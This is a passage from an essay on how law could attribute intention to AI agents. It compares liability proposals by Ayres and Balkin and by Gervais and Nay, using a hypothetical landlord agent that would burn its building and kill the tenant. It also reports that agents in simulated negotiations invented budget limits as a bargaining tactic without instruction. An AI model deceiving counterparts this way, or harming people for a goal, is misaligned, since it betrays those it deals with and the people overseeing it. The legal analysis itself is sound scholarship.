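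Suppose a clerk has never thought about stealing, but there is a 50% chance that he would empty the till if he found it unlocked. The till holds 1,000 units, and his boss forgets to lock it on one day in 100. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5 units a day. An automatic lock that costs 1 unit a day is worth buying, and installing it doesn't wrong the clerk. Putting him in prison would do far more harm, mostly to him, and would punish him for a choice he hasn't made and might never make.

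Now suppose the landlord has a 1% chance of receiving an offer above 20 this year and would certainly burn its building if it did. If we count the tenant's death as a loss of 10,000, the expected harm is 100. Cutting the igniter wire might cause a loss of 1. Unless the landlord has interests of its own, we don't have to weigh its loss of freedom against the tenant's safety, so we can restrain it on weaker evidence than we would need for a person. Switching it off might leave the tenant without heating, but we still wouldn't have to show that the landlord was guilty of anything.

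Intention affects which precautions will work. An insurance form with no room for numbers above 15 may stop a landlord that has never considered a higher offer. The resolved landlord might ask for a different form or hire someone to repair the wire. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to find out what an agent intends, even if they don't want to blame it.

The law already takes this approach to animals, as Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent*. A keeper who knows that his animal is dangerous can be liable for the harm it does, regardless of what the animal intended. Endangerment offences punish people for creating certain risks, even if nobody gets hurt. The blame in these offences is for what a person did about a risk, not for what an animal or a machine would have done.

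### Artificial agents in court

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if humans did them, and want developers to design the agents to obey the law. Many laws depend on what someone intended, so courts have to decide what an AI agent intends or find a way to rule without relying on its intentions.

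In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) prefer to assign liability without relying on an AI program's intentions. They say today's programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do, and they worry that people could escape liability by using a program instead of an employee. They would hold the people who design and use these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. For example, if a language model generates a false list of someone's crimes, they would treat the model like a defective product, not like a careless journalist, and its designers would be liable if they had been negligent in designing or training it.

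Applying the same standards to people might make them too frightened to speak. For that reason, a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs have no liberty of speech to protect. They still consider human intentions, and would say that someone who writes a prompt in order to produce defamatory material about a public figure acts with malice.

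Where the law has to ascribe an intention to a program, they would presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption covers only what a program actually does, unlike the output definition. It also covers foreseeable side effects, which the causal definitions exclude, such as the tenant's death if the landlord burns its building for 100. The presumption might help the tenant's family get compensation, but it wouldn't show what the landlord was trying to achieve.

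Gervais and Nay also want people to bear the responsibility, but they think courts can treat a program's conduct as intentional. They argue that intent has always been a legal tool and not simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man agreed in writing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed an intent to sell. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

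On their view, attributing intent is separate from granting legal personhood. A court could hold a company to a deal that its AI agent negotiated without giving the agent any rights. And if a court treats an agent's conduct as intentional in a contract case, it doesn't have to do so in a criminal case. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for courts to consider:

- how independently the system acts
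- whether it persists with a goal
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

A test of persistence gave an AI agent 50 trials at building a server and introduced problems such as missing software and corrupted files. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations from the same work, agents used made-up budget limits as a bargaining tactic, although nobody had told them to.

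Only the first two factors are evidence of what a system aims at. The others are better understood as reasons to hold a company liable. Under these factors, the same chatbot could count as acting intentionally in a school but not in an engineering office. Gervais and Nay accept this variation because they are not trying to establish whether the chatbot really has intentions.

Gervais and Nay would prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous AI systems. An owner who read the engineer's report on the landlord and left the igniter connected might be reckless, because he knew of the risk and ignored it. Gervais and Nay don't want criminal courts to attribute a guilty mind to the system itself, because nobody can punish it in a morally meaningful way. Dennett's concern about HAL was instead whether it had the right kind of mind.

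This approach needs a person or company to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who agrees that personhood is unnecessary but thinks the main problem is enforcement. She observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted as legal persons through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it. In that case, a court that attributed an intention to the agent would still have nobody to hold liable.

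So these writers need a definition of intention for different purposes:

| | What they need it for | What it has to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Judging the people who use AI, and applying laws that require intent to programs | A person's actual aims, but only the foreseeable consequences of a program's acts |
| Gervais and Nay | Deciding when a company should answer for a program's conduct as if it were intentional | Patterns of behaviour that justify doing so in a particular area of law |
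| Ashton | Telling whether a trading program is spoofing | What the program places its orders for |

Spoofing is difficult for Ayres and Balkin's approach. An honest trading program may foresee that it will cancel most of its orders as prices move. If courts presume that it intends whatever it can foresee, it seems to intend those cancellations when it places the orders, just as a spoofer does. Ayres and Balkin cite a December 2023 bill that would make people liable for certain violations of securities law, whatever they intended, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under a similar rule for spoofing, courts wouldn't have to ask what a program's owner intended. But to tell whether the program had spoofed at all, they would still have to ask why it placed its orders.
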